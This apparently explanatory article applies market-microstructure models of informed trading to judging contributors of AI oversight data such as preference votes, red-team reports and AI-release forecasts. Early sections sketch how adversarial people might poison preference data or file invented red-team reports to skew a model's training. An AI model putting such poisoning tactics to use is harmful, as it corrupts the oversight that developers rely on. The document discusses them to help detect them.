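# Market microstructure models for finding informed and adversarial contributors in AI oversight data

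## What is the problem, and what does finance offer?

Market microstructure is the branch of finance that studies how individual trades take place and how they determine prices. One of its central problems is that some of the people a dealer trades with know more than the dealer about what the asset is worth, most do not, and the dealer cannot tell them apart. Since the 1970s, economists have modelled how dealers in this position choose the prices they quote and learn from incoming orders, and have developed measures of how much informed trading a market contains.

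People who oversee AI systems face a similar problem. They rely on oversight data, the records that people use to judge or train AI systems: labels, preference votes, reports from people who attack a model to find its faults, and forecasts about AI. Much of it comes from contributors the overseer has never met. An informed contributor gives input that reflects knowledge of the true answer the overseer lacks. A noise contributor's input carries little or no information about the true answer. An adversarial contributor wants the record to end up wrong, whether or not they know the true answer.

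### One submission, three possible senders

To collect preference votes, a company that trains a language model shows a person two answers to the same question and records which one the person prefers. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the company then adjusts the model towards the kind of answer people chose. *Learning From Crowdsourced Noisy Labels* (Ibrahim, Traganitis and colleagues, 2024) lists RLHF among the main uses of crowdsourced labels and attributes the errors in such labels to annotators' limited expertise and unreliability. The labels are hard to check because there are so many of them. For example, ImageNet, a well-known collection of labelled pictures, contains about 14 million annotations from roughly 25,000 online workers.

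Suppose the question is how much paracetamol an adult can safely take in a day. Answer A is short and correct, answer B is long, friendly and wrong, and someone votes for A. The voter may be a pharmacist who knows the limit, a bored worker who clicked whichever answer was on the left, or someone who plans to corrupt the model's advice on another subject and is building a good record by voting honestly on easy questions. An overseer who does not know the safe dose also cannot rule out that the vote is a lie.

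The second kind of data comes from red-teaming, in which people attack a system so that its developer can fix the faults they find. Different kinds of senders could file the same report, for example that a model will help a user break into an email account if the user first poses as the account's owner. One sender may be a tester who has repeated the attack many times and knows that it works. Another may have seen one odd output, never tried again, and mistaken ordinary password advice for something dangerous. An adversarial sender may have invented the exchange so that the developer makes the model refuse harmless requests, or may have reported a real but minor fault to distract reviewers from a serious one.

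Forecasts are the third kind, and a real example comes from Kalshi, a federally regulated US exchange that lists contracts on future events. Under *MODELRELEASE*, Kalshi's terms for contracts on AI releases, a contract pays $1 if a named organisation releases a named model to the public before a given date. A release to some paying members counts, but a closed beta does not. In the summer of 2026, traders could bet on whether OpenAI would release "a model called GPT-6 or greater" before October 1. OpenAI had announced a model, Astra, without saying whether it would have that name. On September 2, the contract's price rose from about 19 cents at 11 a.m. to about 84 cents by 12:30, according to *GPT-6 Release Date Odds* (Hari, 2026), an article on a betting-advice site. Hari found no statement from OpenAI that could explain the jump.

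The buyers may have included someone who had seen the launch page, people copying other buyers, or someone who wanted the public forecast to be wrong, for example to make a competitor hurry. A purchase looks the same in each case. Even the outcome may not distinguish them, because a lucky guess and a leak can both lead to a correct bet.

One kind of data can also affect another. Polymarket Explorer's *Which company has best AI model end of 2026?* describes a contract on Polymarket, a competitor of Kalshi, that pays according to the Chatbot Arena leaderboard. That leaderboard ranks models by people's votes between pairs of answers. Someone who cast enough dishonest votes could be an adversarial contributor to the leaderboard and therefore an informed contributor to the market.

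### Makers, takers and prices

At 3:05 p.m. on September 2, Hari recorded a bid of 87 cents and an ask of 89 cents for the GPT-6 contract. The bid is the highest price at which anyone is offering to buy, and the ask is the lowest price at which anyone is offering to sell. People who post these standing offers are makers, and people who accept them are takers. A market maker posts offers both to buy and to sell. The spread is the gap between the bid and the ask, here 2 cents. A market maker who buys from one taker at 87 cents and sells to another at 89 keeps those 2 cents however the contract settles.

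At settlement, once the outcome is known, the contract pays $1 if the event happened and $0 if it did not, so traders read its price as a probability. Someone who thinks the event has a 95% chance values the contract at 95 cents and expects to gain by buying at 89. Someone who thinks the chance is 80% expects to gain by selling at 87. Their trades push the price to a level where neither side sees an easy profit, and a price near 88 cents then corresponds to a chance of about 88%. Bartlett and O'Hara (2026), in *Adverse Selection in Prediction Markets*, note that this reading requires risk neutrality, meaning that traders care only about the average payoff and not its uncertainty. Thin trading can also distort the reading. On the same afternoon, the asking price was 94 cents for a GPT-6 release before November 1 and 93 cents for a release before 2027, although the second event includes the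 first.

Order flow is the sequence of buy and sell orders. Signed order flow is purchases minus sales by takers, so it shows whether the traders unwilling to wait are net buyers or net sellers. Kalshi records which party to each trade was the taker. Researchers who work with stock data usually have to infer this with an algorithm that makes mistakes.

Suppose that on the morning of September 2 a maker had left an offer to sell at 25 cents, and an OpenAI employee accepted it, knowing that the model would launch in time and under the name GPT-6. The maker collects 25 cents and owes $1 at settlement, a loss of 75 cents. If the employee had known that the launch would not meet the contract's terms, they would have left the offer alone. This is adverse selection, in which a party loses because those who choose to deal with it tend to know more than it does. *What Does It Take to Win the Trading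 Game?* (Treynor, 1981) emphasizes that the other side chose to trade. Traders tend to assume that the person on the other side is a random investor, when in fact that person comes from a much smaller group with a reason to trade.

### What one contribution should do to a belief

A receiver who cannot see who is informed can still learn from what arrives. The tool is Bayes' rule, and it is simplest in terms of odds. If p is the probability that a claim is true, the odds are p/(1 − p), so a probability of 80% means odds of 4 to 1. The rule is:

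new odds = old odds × (probability of the evidence if the claim is true) / (probability of the evidence if it is false)

The fraction on the right is the likelihood ratio. In the paracetamol example, suppose the overseer at first thinks answers A and B are equally likely to be correct, so the odds are 1. Someone who picks the correct answer 80% of the time then votes for A. Such a person votes for A with probability 0.8 if A is correct and 0.2 if it is not, so the likelihood ratio is 4 and the overseer's belief in A rises to 80%. The table repeats the calculation for other voters. The accuracy figures are invented for illustration.

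| Who voted for A | How often they pick the correct answer | Likelihood ratio | Change in log-odds | Belief in A afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Informed | 80% | 4 | +1.39 | 80% |
| Noise | 50% | 1 | 0 | 50% |
| Adversarial | 20% | 0.25 | −1.39 | 20% |
| Unknown: half informed, a quarter noise, a quarter adversarial | 57.5% | 1.35 | +0.30 | 57.5% |

A known adversary who knows the answer and usually votes against it is as useful as an honest expert, because the overseer can reverse the vote. Votes are less useful when the overseer doesn't know who cast them. In the last row, half of the crowd is good, but a single anonymous vote raises the overseer's confidence from 50% to only 57.5%.

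The fourth column uses log-odds, the logarithm of p/(1 − p). Taking logarithms turns the multiplication in Bayes' rule into addition, so independent pieces of evidence add up. If a second voter, correct 60% of the time, also chooses A, the likelihood ratio is 0.6/0.4 = 1.5, which adds 0.41. The total is 1.79, or odds of 6 to 1, and the belief is about 86%. Ibrahim and colleagues give the general rule for labels, which is to choose the answer with the highest sum of log-probabilities, with one term for the starting belief and one for each annotator's response. This works only if annotators err independently given the true answer. For example, two voters who copied from the same website should not count twice. The rule also requires each annotator's accuracy, which the overseer normally has to estimate.

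Log-odds also suit prices. Evidence with a likelihood ratio of 1.5 moves a contract from 50 to 60 cents, but it moves a contract at 90 cents only to about 93. For this reason, Bartlett and O'Hara convert prices to log-odds before they compute Kyle's lambda, which measures how far the price moves for each unit of signed order flow. The odds implied by the GPT-6 contract's price rose from about 0.23 to about 5.25, a factor of 22. An observer who thought 19 cents was a fair price before noon should have accepted 84 cents afterwards only if the buying was about 22 times as likely when the contract was going to pay as when it was not.

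### Why dealers lose, and who pays

The idea that dealers lose to better-informed customers goes back to "The Only Game in Town", a three-page 1971 article in the *Financial Analysts Journal*. Jack Treynor, then the journal's editor, wrote it under the name of Walter Bagehot, a nineteenth-century editor of *The Economist*, as Richard Roll recalls in the American Finance Association's *Jack Treynor, Modest Genius* (2017).

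Bagehot divided the people who trade with a market maker into three groups (Brigida 2022, *The Only Game in Town Trader Description*). The market maker loses to informed traders and gains from both liquidity traders, who buy or sell for ordinary investment purposes, and people who wrongly think they have special information. For the market maker to stay in business, "his gains from liquidity-motivated transactors must exceed his losses" to the informed (Bagehot, quoted in Roşu 2022, *Dynamic Adverse Selection and Liquidity*). A wider spread reduces the market maker's loss on each informed trade but increases what everyone else pays.

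A market maker can break even by recovering from uninformed takers what it loses to informed ones. Suppose a $1 contract has an even chance of paying, and one taker in twenty knows the outcome while the other nineteen trade at random whatever the price. If the market maker sells at 52.5 cents, it loses 47.5 cents to each informed buyer and gains an average of 2.5 cents from each of the nineteen uninformed buyers, which also comes to 47.5 cents. The same calculation for buying gives a bid of 47.5 cents, so the spread is 5 cents. If one taker in five knows the outcome, the ask has to rise to 60 cents and the bid has to fall to 40, which widens the spread to 20 cents.

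Because of that cost, random trades lose money on average. Someone who flipped a coin to decide whether to buy GPT-6 at 89 cents or sell it at 87 would lose a cent on average, measured from the midpoint of 88. Investors used to overlook this when they argued for frequent trading. According to the abstract of Treynor (1995), *The Only Game in Town*, a reprint under his own name, they reasoned that if random trades win as often as they lose, trading on any information at all should do better than break even.

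Copeland and Galai (1983) formalised Bagehot's account in *Information Effects on the Bid‐Ask Spread*. Their market maker chooses the spread that maximises expected revenue from liquidity traders minus expected losses to informed ones. They compared a standing quote to a pair of options. An offer to sell at 89 cents is like a call option because it gives other traders the right, but not the obligation, to buy at that price. An offer to buy at 87 cents is like a put option because it gives them the right to sell. Informed traders use these rights only when doing so is profitable. Options are worth more when prices swing widely, so the model predicts wider spreads for volatile assets. It also predicts narrower spreads in busy, deep markets. Glosten and Milgrom (1985), in *Bid, Ask and Transaction Prices in a Specialist Market*, credited both works and added a dealer who learns from each trade.

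Bagehot's category of liquidity traders doesn't carry over directly from the stock market to prediction markets, where, as Bartlett and O'Hara observe, nobody trades to rebalance a pension. On Kalshi, the money comes instead from people who have an opinion but no specific information, whom Bagehot called "quasi-informed". They are probably also the closest match to noise contributors in oversight data, who may be entirely sincere.

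### Informed does not mean illegal

In everyday speech, "informed trading" suggests a crime, and some informed trading may be criminal. In June 2026, US authorities charged a Google employee with insider trading over Polymarket bets that won more than $1 million, allegedly with the help of company data (Hively, 2026, *FBI Claims Google Employee Won Over $1M On Polymarket Bets*). OpenAI dismissed an employee for allegedly using confidential information on prediction markets, according to Gizmodo's *The Great Insider Trading Reckoning Reportedly Hits OpenAI*, which cites *Wired*. Other cases are less clear. In December 2025, four Polymarket accounts together made over $13,000 by betting on an OpenAI release days before GPT-5.2 came out. The Information's *Polymarket Bets on OpenAI, Google Raise Insider Trading Suspicions* reported suspicions that such accounts had private information, but the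 trades alone are also consistent with luck.

Economists use "insider" more broadly than the law does. Glosten and Milgrom call their informed traders insiders for convenience, but add that they may just be people who are particularly skilled at processing public information. Bartlett and O'Hara likewise count a trader's own research as a source of informed trading, alongside inside information. They illustrate inside information with a Kalshi contract on whether Jeff Bezos would attend the 2026 Super Bowl. His stepson mentioned the family's plans at a fraternity event, fraternity brothers bet that Bezos would stay away, and the price fell from roughly 70 cents to 30. A stranger who had worked out the same answer from public flight records would have cost the market makers just as much. Whether a trade is lawful depends on where the trader's knowledge came from and what duties the trader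 owed, neither of which is recorded in the order.

An overseer also needs to check whether a report is accurate separately from whether its information was obtained legitimately. A red-teamer may have found a fault through patient testing or through a leaked internal document, and the report can be equally accurate either way. The finance models apply only to the accuracy check.

The question is whether an overseer who sees only the contributions can infer which are informed and which are harmful. A dealer can survive without identifying informed customers, because a good estimate of how many there are is enough to set the spread. An overseer usually needs to identify the informed contributors, and wants their contributions, whereas a dealer fears informed trades. The evidence for the models comes from markets, and their use on labels and red-teaming reports is still a proposal.

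## How does a market maker learn from orders?

A market maker who sells a $1 contract at 60 cents and buys it at 40 breaks even if one taker in five knows the outcome. Those quotes are right only for the first trade. A taker's purchase is evidence that the contract will pay, so the market maker should raise both prices after a taker buys and lower them after a taker sells. Two papers published in 1985 worked out by how much. In Glosten and Milgrom's model, takers arrive one at a time and each trades a single unit. In *Continuous Auctions and Insider Trading*, Kyle studied a single insider who decides how much to trade and hides the order among everyone else's.

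### One customer at a time

Every round of Glosten and Milgrom's model follows the same sequence. The market maker posts a bid and an ask, each good for one unit. A customer arrives, hears the two prices, and buys, sells or leaves. The market maker can then change the prices before the next customer arrives. The assumptions are:

- The asset has a value that will become public at a later date. Until then, informed customers know something about it that the market maker does not.
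- Customers arrive one at a time, at random and anonymously, and every order is for one unit.
- The market maker knows the probabilities behind the arrivals, including the share of customers who are informed.
- Uninformed customers trade for personal reasons, such as a new job or an illness, that have nothing to do with the asset's value.
- Everyone is risk-neutral.
- The market maker has no costs and never runs out of cash or of the asset.
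- Competition keeps the market maker's expected profit at zero on every purchase and on every sale.

There would be no market without the uninformed customers. If everyone were rational and equally keen to own the asset, the only reason to trade would be better information, and the market maker would set a spread so wide that nobody would trade.

Under the zero-profit assumption, the ask must equal the asset's expected value given that the next customer buys, and the bid must equal its expected value given that the next customer sells. A market maker who posts these prices never regrets a trade. When a customer buys, the market maker raises its estimate of the asset's value, but only to the ask it was just paid.

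Take a contract that pays $1 or nothing with equal probability. Suppose that 20% of customers know the outcome and that the other 80% buy or sell at random, whatever the price. If the contract is going to pay, all the informed customers buy and so do half of the others, so the next customer buys with probability 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.6. If the contract is going to be worthless, only the uninformed ever buy, and the probability is 0.4. Bayes' rule then gives the ask:

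ask = (0.5 × 0.6) / (0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.4) = 0.60

The same calculation for a sale gives a bid of 0.40.

After one purchase, the market maker's estimate is 0.60, and it uses that estimate to set the next pair of quotes. A second purchase multiplies the odds by 0.6/0.4 = 1.5 again, raising them to 2.25 to 1, a probability of 0.69. A sale divides the odds by 1.5, so a purchase and a sale cancel out, and the estimate depends only on the number of purchases minus the number of sales.

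| Purchases minus sales so far | Estimate | Bid | Ask | Spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.60 | 20 cents |
| 1 | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.69 | 19 cents |
| 2 | 0.69 | 0.60 | 0.77 | 17 cents |
| 5 | 0.88 | 0.84 | 0.92 | 8 cents |
| 10 | 0.983 | 0.975 | 0.989 | 1.4 cents |

Each purchase raises the market maker's log-odds by the same amount, and each sale lowers them by that amount. If a share α of traders is informed, the amount is log((1 + α)/(1 − α)), which is 0.41 here, where α = 0.2. An overseer would give the same weight to an anonymous vote from a crowd in which 20% always know the answer and the rest guess.

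The price of each trade is the market maker's best estimate after that trade, so nobody can predict the next price change from past prices alone. If the spread instead covered the market maker's costs, prices would bounce between the bid and the ask, and a fall would tend to follow a rise. Glosten and Milgrom suggested that researchers could use this difference to estimate how much of a real spread comes from adverse selection.

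### What a purchase shows about the buyer

The market maker in this example learns a lot about the contract but very little about the customer. Before the first trade, a customer has a 20% chance of being informed. After that customer buys, the chance is still 20%, because at even odds an informed customer is no more likely to buy than an uninformed one. If the next customer also buys, the chance that the first was informed rises to 23%, because the first purchase is now more likely to have been correct. If the contract pays, that chance rises to 33%. If the contract is worthless, the chance falls to zero, but only because informed customers in this example are never wrong.

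One winning trade therefore leaves the buyer twice as likely to be uninformed as informed. A record of five correct trades, each made at even odds, would be much stronger evidence, raising the chance that a customer is informed from 20% to 89%. The model's market maker doesn't need such records to set its prices, and it cannot keep them because its customers are anonymous.

### When the spread widens and when the market closes

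In the example, the first spread equals the informed share, so it is 20 cents when 20% of customers are informed and 40 cents when 40% are. When more customers are informed, a purchase is stronger evidence that the contract will pay, so the market maker's estimate moves further. Glosten and Milgrom proved that, for a given history of trades, the spread also widens when informed customers have better information or when uninformed customers are more sensitive to price.

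A market maker may not know whether any informed trader is present. *A Limit Order Market with Uncertain Informed Trading Participation* (2026) models a market that may have one insider. In its main example, the spread is proportional to the probability that the insider exists, and it is narrower than it would be if everyone were sure the insider existed.

When more customers are informed, the spread starts wider but narrows faster, because each trade is more informative and the market maker learns more quickly. The market maker in the example needs an average of 230 trades to become 99% sure of the right answer if 10% of customers are informed, and 60 if 20% are. After 20 trades with a typical balance of purchases and sales, the spread would be about 10 cents if 10% of customers are informed and about 0.2 cents if 40% are. A narrow spread can therefore mean either that few customers are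 informed or that many are and have already traded.

Glosten and Milgrom found a general version of this result. If purchases and sales are reasonably balanced, the expected value of the number of trades times the squared average spread has an upper limit that does not depend on how many insiders there are or when they arrive. The average spread must therefore shrink over a long series of trades.

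Sometimes no pair of quotes lets the market maker break even. This can happen when uninformed customers care about the price, because each increase in the ask drives some of them away. If they ignored the price, a high enough ask would always cover the losses to informed buyers.

Glosten and Milgrom gave an equation for customers of this second kind, which we can apply to the $1 contract. Suppose uninformed customers' personal values for the contract are spread evenly between $0 and $1, and each customer buys only if the ask is below their value. At an ask of A, a fraction 1 − A of them buy. The break-even ask is then 0.5 + α/(2(1 − α)), and the bid is the same distance below 0.5.

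| Informed share | Spread if uninformed customers ignore the price | Spread if they respond to it |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10 cents | 11 cents |
| 20% | 20 cents | 25 cents |
| 30% | 30 cents | 43 cents |
| 40% | 40 cents | 67 cents |
| 50% | 50 cents | no trade |

At an informed share of 50%, the ask reaches $1 and the bid reaches zero, so nobody has a reason to trade. Because the market maker learns only from trades, the market stays closed and the informed customers keep their advantage until they leave or the news comes out some other way. Glosten and Milgrom pointed out that everyone in their example could be better off if the market maker accepted losses on early trades and recovered them on later ones, because the early trades would reveal information that makes later trading possible.

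### An insider who chooses how much to trade

In Glosten and Milgrom's model, informed customers buy whenever the ask is below what they think the asset is worth, and they don't try to disguise themselves. A real insider who could trade any quantity would consider how the order affects the price, which is the problem Kyle solved.

In the version with one round of trading, Kyle assumed the following:

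- The asset's value v follows a normal distribution with mean p0 and variance Σ0.
- One risk-neutral insider knows v exactly, and nobody else has any private information about it.
- Noise traders place a combined order u, which follows a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation σu and is independent of v. Negative numbers are sales.
- The insider chooses an order x knowing v but not u, and cannot make the order conditional on the price.
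- The market makers see only the total, x + u, and then trade whatever quantity clears the market.
- Competition among risk-neutral market makers sets the price equal to the expected value of v given that total.

Everyone trades at one price, with no separate bid and ask. The market makers choose that price after they see the orders, and how strongly it responds to the orders reflects adverse selection.

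To find the equilibrium, suppose that the market makers move the price in proportion to the total order, so that the price is p0 + λ(x + u). The number λ is Kyle's lambda. Noise orders average zero, so an insider who orders x shares expects to pay p0 + λx for each of them. The expected profit is:

x(v − p0 − λx)

This is largest at x = (v − p0)/(2λ). The insider's order is therefore β(v − p0), where β = 1/(2λ).

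The market makers have to estimate v from the total order. When everything follows a normal distribution, the best estimate is a straight line whose slope is the covariance of v with the total, divided by the variance of the total:

λ = βΣ0 / (β²Σ0 + σu²)

Each side's rule is now a best response to the other's. Replacing λ with 1/(2β) and simplifying leaves β²Σ0 = σu², so:

β = σu/√Σ0 and λ = √Σ0/(2σu)

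Suppose the standard deviation of the value, √Σ0, is $10 and the standard deviation of noise orders, σu, is 1,000 shares. Then β is 100 shares for each dollar of mispricing, and λ is $0.005 a share, so an order for 1,000 shares moves the price by $5. If the share starts at $50 and the insider knows it is worth $60, the insider orders 1,000 shares, expects to pay $55 a share, and expects a profit of $5,000. An order for 500 shares would be cheaper per share but earn only $3,750. An order for 1,500 would raise the price to $57.50 and also earn $3,750, and an order for 2,000 would earn nothing.

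The actual price depends on the noise traders' orders. If they sell 1,500 shares in the same round, the total is minus 500 shares and the price falls to $47.50, even though the insider was buying. The market makers break even on average, so the insider's expected profit of $5,000 comes entirely from the noise traders, who lose money because their orders tend to push the price up when they buy and down when they sell.

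### Why more noise does not hide more information

Kyle's central result is that exactly half of the prior variance remains after one round of trading, however much noise there is, so an insider's information is no harder to detect in a noisier market. In the example, the variance falls from 100 to 50, which reduces the standard deviation of the market makers' uncertainty from $10 to about $7.07.

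This happens because the insider scales the order to the noise. The equation β²Σ0 = σu² means that the insider's order has the same variance as the noise traders'. Information and noise each make up half of the total's variance, so the market makers can always remove half of their uncertainty. The next table repeats the example of a share worth $10 more than its $50 starting price, with different amounts of noise.

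| Standard deviation of noise orders | Insider's order | λ | Expected price | Insider's expected profit | Prior variance remaining |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 shares | 100 shares | $0.05 | $55 | $500 | 50% |
| 1,000 shares | 1,000 shares | $0.005 | $55 | $5,000 | 50% |
| 10,000 shares | 10,000 shares | $0.0005 | $55 | $50,000 | 50% |

More noise would hide the information if the insider did not adjust. If the noise grew from 1,000 shares to 10,000 and the insider still traded 100 shares per dollar, 99% of the variance would remain. But the insider would be giving up most of the available profit.

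Kyle's lambda therefore measures the amount of private information relative to noise. Lambda in the last row of the table is a hundredth of its value in the first, yet the insider knows just as much and earns a hundred times more. A low estimate of lambda from market data therefore does not rule out an insider.

The market makers can also only roughly estimate the insider's order from the total. Since the insider's order and the noise vary equally, the best guess is always that half of the total came from the insider. If the total is 2,000 shares, the best guess is that the insider ordered 1,000, but all 2,000 could be noise in a round when the insider had no reason to trade.

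Kyle noted that the result would disappear if the insider were risk-averse. Such an insider would dislike taking larger positions in a noisier market, and so would not increase the order in full proportion to the noise.

### Many rounds of trading

With only one round, the insider has no reason to save information for later. Kyle also solved the model for a day divided into any number of rounds. The insider sees all past prices before each order, the market makers see all past totals, and the noise orders in different rounds are independent. Buying now raises the price the insider would pay later, so the insider holds back.

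In Kyle's equations for two equal rounds, the first round leaves 69% of the prior variance, compared with 50% when there is only one round. The second round halves what is left, to 35%. The insider uses less of the information in the first round, but the market makers end the day knowing more than they would after a single round.

As the rounds become more frequent, the model approaches continuous trading. The remaining variance falls in a straight line over the day and reaches zero at the close, when the price reaches the true value. Lambda stays constant at √Σ0/σu, where σu is now the standard deviation of a whole day's noise orders. With the same numbers as before, lambda is $0.01 a share and the insider's expected profit is $10,000, both twice as large as in a single round.

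Lambda has to be constant because the insider would exploit any change in it. If orders moved the price less later in the day, the insider could buy heavily in the morning, driving the price up, and sell in the afternoon for a higher average price than they paid. They could make unlimited profits by repeating this on a larger scale. If orders moved the price more later in the day, the insider would trade on all their information immediately.

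Noise traders cause almost all of the price movement from minute to minute because the insider's trades are small by comparison, but the insider's trades determine where the price ends up. Noise orders are always as likely to be purchases as sales, so they largely cancel out over time, while the insider keeps trading towards the true value. Market makers cannot identify the insider from any single order, so they learn from the slow accumulation of orders on one side.

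*Insider Trading in Continuous Time* (Back, 1992) extended the continuous model to values that do not follow a normal distribution. In its equilibrium, the insider never places a single large order.

### What happens when the assumptions change

Kyle proved that no other equilibrium with straight-line rules exists, but he left open whether one exists with more complicated rules. *The one-period Kyle model has one equilibrium* (2026) contains a proof that none does, so the formula for lambda is the model's only prediction for one round. The proof needs the normal distribution. According to the same paper, Cho and El Karoui found that when the value can take only two levels, as with a contract that pays $1 or nothing, there is a single equilibrium in which the price is a strongly curved function of orders. The formula λ = √Σ0/(2σu) therefore does not strictly apply to such a contract.

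In Kyle's model, noise traders are equally active all day. *Insider trading, stochastic liquidity, and equilibrium prices* (Collin-Dufresne and Fos, 2012) lets the amount of noise trading vary randomly, and both the insider and the market maker observe it. The insider trades more when there is a lot of noise and price impact is low, and waits when the market is quiet. Lambda therefore changes during the day even if the insider's advantage does not. In one version of the model, where changes in noise cannot be forecast, none of the variation in lambda reflects a change in private information.

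Noise traders also do not react to prices in Kyle's model. *A Continuous-Time Kyle Model with Price-Responsive Traders* (Noh, 2026) adds momentum traders, who buy after the price rises, and contrarians, who sell after it rises. When these traders respond weakly, the equilibrium is unique and close to Kyle's. Strong responses can make small price movements grow, and there may be more than one equilibrium, so the same orders could support different prices.

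A single insider can wait to trade because nobody else has the information. When there are several insiders, each has to consider what the others know and how soon they will trade on it. *Existence and convergence of discrete-time Kyle models with multiple insiders* (2026) proves that an equilibrium still exists when the insiders each have partial information of equal quality.

Glosten and Milgrom assume that every order is for one unit, so their market maker can't learn from order size. Easley and O'Hara later showed that large orders carry more information, because informed traders prefer to trade more when their information is more valuable. They also showed that a period without trades suggests there is no news. *Liquidity Premium and Investment Horizons* (Aldridge, 2026) reviews this work and describes a result by Back and Baruch that connects the two 1985 models. As trades in the Glosten-Milgrom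 model become smaller and more frequent, its equilibrium approaches Kyle's continuous one.

Informed traders in both models move the price towards the truth because that is how they profit. Neither model includes a trader who is willing to lose money to make the price wrong. This is probably the most important omission for an overseer who worries about adversarial contributors.

### A market maker who sees orders through added noise

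Some cryptocurrency exchanges hide individual orders to protect users' privacy. *The Privacy Subsidy in Market Microstructure* (Nakamura, 2026) analyzes both models when the market maker must set prices from a deliberately blurred record of the orders but still complete the real trades.

If the exchange in Kyle's model adds random privacy noise with standard deviation σε to the total that the market maker sees, the formulas for β and λ stay the same, except that √(σu² + σε²) replaces σu. The added noise helps hide the insider's orders, so the insider trades more, and half of the prior variance still remains after one round. Because the privacy noise isn't a real order, no trader loses money on it, and the market maker covers part of the insider's profit. If the exchange adds as much noise as the noise traders create, 1,000 shares in the earlier example, the insider's expected profit rises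 from $5,000 to about $7,070 and the noise traders' expected loss falls from $5,000 to about $3,540. The market maker, who used to break even, now loses about $3,540 a round on average.

If the exchange in the Glosten-Milgrom model reports 10% of purchases as sales and 10% of sales as purchases, a reported purchase is weaker evidence that the contract will pay. With 20% of customers informed, the first spread narrows from 20 cents to 16. Informed customers still trade on the correct side, so the narrower spread doesn't cover the losses to them, and the market maker loses an average of 2 cents a trade.

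Nakamura proved that a market maker who quotes the best estimate from the blurred record will lose money on the real orders whenever the blurring hides part of the informed trading. Nakamura calls this loss the privacy subsidy. The exchange can recover it with a fee on each trade, which returns everyone to the position they would have had without the privacy noise, as long as the fee does not discourage trading. If it does, some worthwhile trades will not take place, but when the privacy noise is small, the value lost is much smaller than the subsidy.

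## How is informed trading measured?

The market makers in the 1985 models know how much informed trading to expect, but a researcher studying a real market has to estimate it from records of prices and trades. Kyle's lambda and a regression by Glosten and Harris measure how much prices move when orders arrive. PIN and VPIN measure the imbalance between purchases and sales.

### Estimating Kyle's lambda

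Kyle's formula for lambda contains quantities that nobody outside the model can observe, so researchers estimate it as the slope of a line. Bartlett and O'Hara divide the history of each Kalshi contract into five-minute intervals. For each interval, they record the signed order flow and how far the price moved. They then fit the equation:

price change = a + λ × signed order flow + error

If the price tends to rise by 2 cents when takers buy 200 more contracts than they sell, and by 4 cents when they buy 400 more, lambda is 0.01 cents per contract. Bartlett and O'Hara estimate lambda only for contracts that traded in at least 50 intervals.

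Prices must stay between 0 and 1, which distorts this regression, so Bartlett and O'Hara measure the price change in log-odds. On that scale, a move from 50 to 51 cents is 0.04, and a move from 5 to 6 cents is 0.19. In the earlier Glosten-Milgrom example, every purchase adds the same amount to the log-odds. Measured in cents, lambda would be about 18 times as large at a price of 50 cents as at 98, although the share of informed customers is the same.

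Log-odds also have no upper or lower limit, so a statistician can use ordinary bell-shaped errors. In cents, such errors would sometimes imply a price below zero or above $1 (Madrigal-Cianci, Monsalve Maya and Breakey, 2026, *Prediction Markets as Bayesian Inverse Problems*).

The slope, lambda, doesn't prove the orders caused the price change. If a news report moves the price and also makes people buy within the same five minutes, the regression attributes the whole move to the purchases. Lambda can also miss an informed trader who posts an offer and waits, because signed order flow records only whether the taker bought or sold.

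### Lasting and temporary price changes

Orders can move prices without carrying any information. A market maker who has just sold more than they wanted to may raise the ask to put off further buyers, and lower it again once someone sells. In 1988, Glosten and Harris proposed a way to separate this temporary effect from a lasting one. Bartlett and O'Hara's version adds one term to the regression for lambda:

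price change = a + γ₁ × signed order flow + γ₂ × change in signed order flow + error

Here γ₁ is the permanent price impact and γ₂ the transitory one. Suppose γ₁ is 0.02 cents per contract and γ₂ is 0.01. Orders have been in balance, and then takers buy 100 more contracts than they sell. Signed order flow is 100 and has risen by 100, so the price goes up by 2 + 1 = 3 cents. In the next interval, orders are in balance again. Signed order flow is zero and has fallen by 100, so the price drops by 1 cent and ends 2 cents above where it started.

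Researchers treat the permanent part as the effect of information, since traders have no reason to undo a justified price change. But in this regression "permanent" only means that the price did not fall back when the orders did. If a crowd of overconfident buyers pushed a price up and it took a week to drift down, most of the rise would count as permanent. γ₁ also doesn't independently confirm lambda, because both come from the same prices and orders. On Kalshi, where Bartlett and O'Hara found almost no transitory impact, the two estimates had a correlation of 0.86 across contracts.

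Neither regression shows whether the price moved towards the truth. Madrigal-Cianci and colleagues define informed traders as those who push the log-odds towards the true outcome, noise traders as those who push them in a direction unrelated to it, and adversarial traders as those who push them away from it. A steady rise in the price could then come from informed traders if the event is going to happen, or from adversarial traders if it is not. The model can fit both explanations equally well, so Madrigal-Cianci and colleagues rule one out by assuming in advance which direction each group pushes the price.

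### PIN and the tree of news days

Easley, Kiefer, O'Hara and Paperman introduced PIN, the probability of informed trading, in 1996. It uses only the number of purchases and the number of sales on each day. Easley, López de Prado and O'Hara (2012), in *Flow Toxicity and Liquidity in a High Frequency World*, describe the model behind it as a tree with two branchings:

- At the start of each day, there is news with probability α. Otherwise there is none.
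- If there is news, it is bad with probability δ and good with probability 1 − δ.
- Informed traders place an average of μ orders on a day with news and none on other days. They buy on good news and sell on bad.
- Uninformed traders place an average of εb purchases and εs sales every day, whether or not there is news.

An average day therefore has αμ informed orders, and the informed share of all orders is:

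PIN = αμ / (αμ + εb + εs)

With α = 0.4, μ = 50 and both ε equal to 80, PIN is 20/180, or 0.11. If good and bad news are equally likely, the days look like this:

| Kind of day | Probability | Average purchases | Average sales |
|---|---|---|---|
| No news | 60% | 80 | 80 |
| Good news | 20% | 130 | 80 |
| Bad news | 20% | 80 | 130 |

The researcher sees only the daily counts, not which kind of day produced them. A computer searches for the values of α, δ, μ and ε that make the observed counts most probable, on the assumption that orders of each kind arrive at random at a constant average rate. Roughly, the ordinary days determine ε, the size of the excess on unusual days determines μ, and the number of unusual days determines α and δ.

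Once the researcher has these values, Bayes' rule gives the probability that a particular day had news. In the example, a day with 130 purchases and 80 sales almost certainly had good news, while a day with 105 purchases and 80 sales had a 47% probability of good news.

PIN is an average over all days. In the example it is 11%, but informed traders place 24% of the orders on a day with news and none on a day without. PIN determines the first spread of the day, which the market maker sets before seeing any orders. When good and bad news are equally likely and both ε are the same, that spread is PIN multiplied by the difference between the asset's two possible values. For a share that will be worth either $52 or $48, the spread would be 44 cents.

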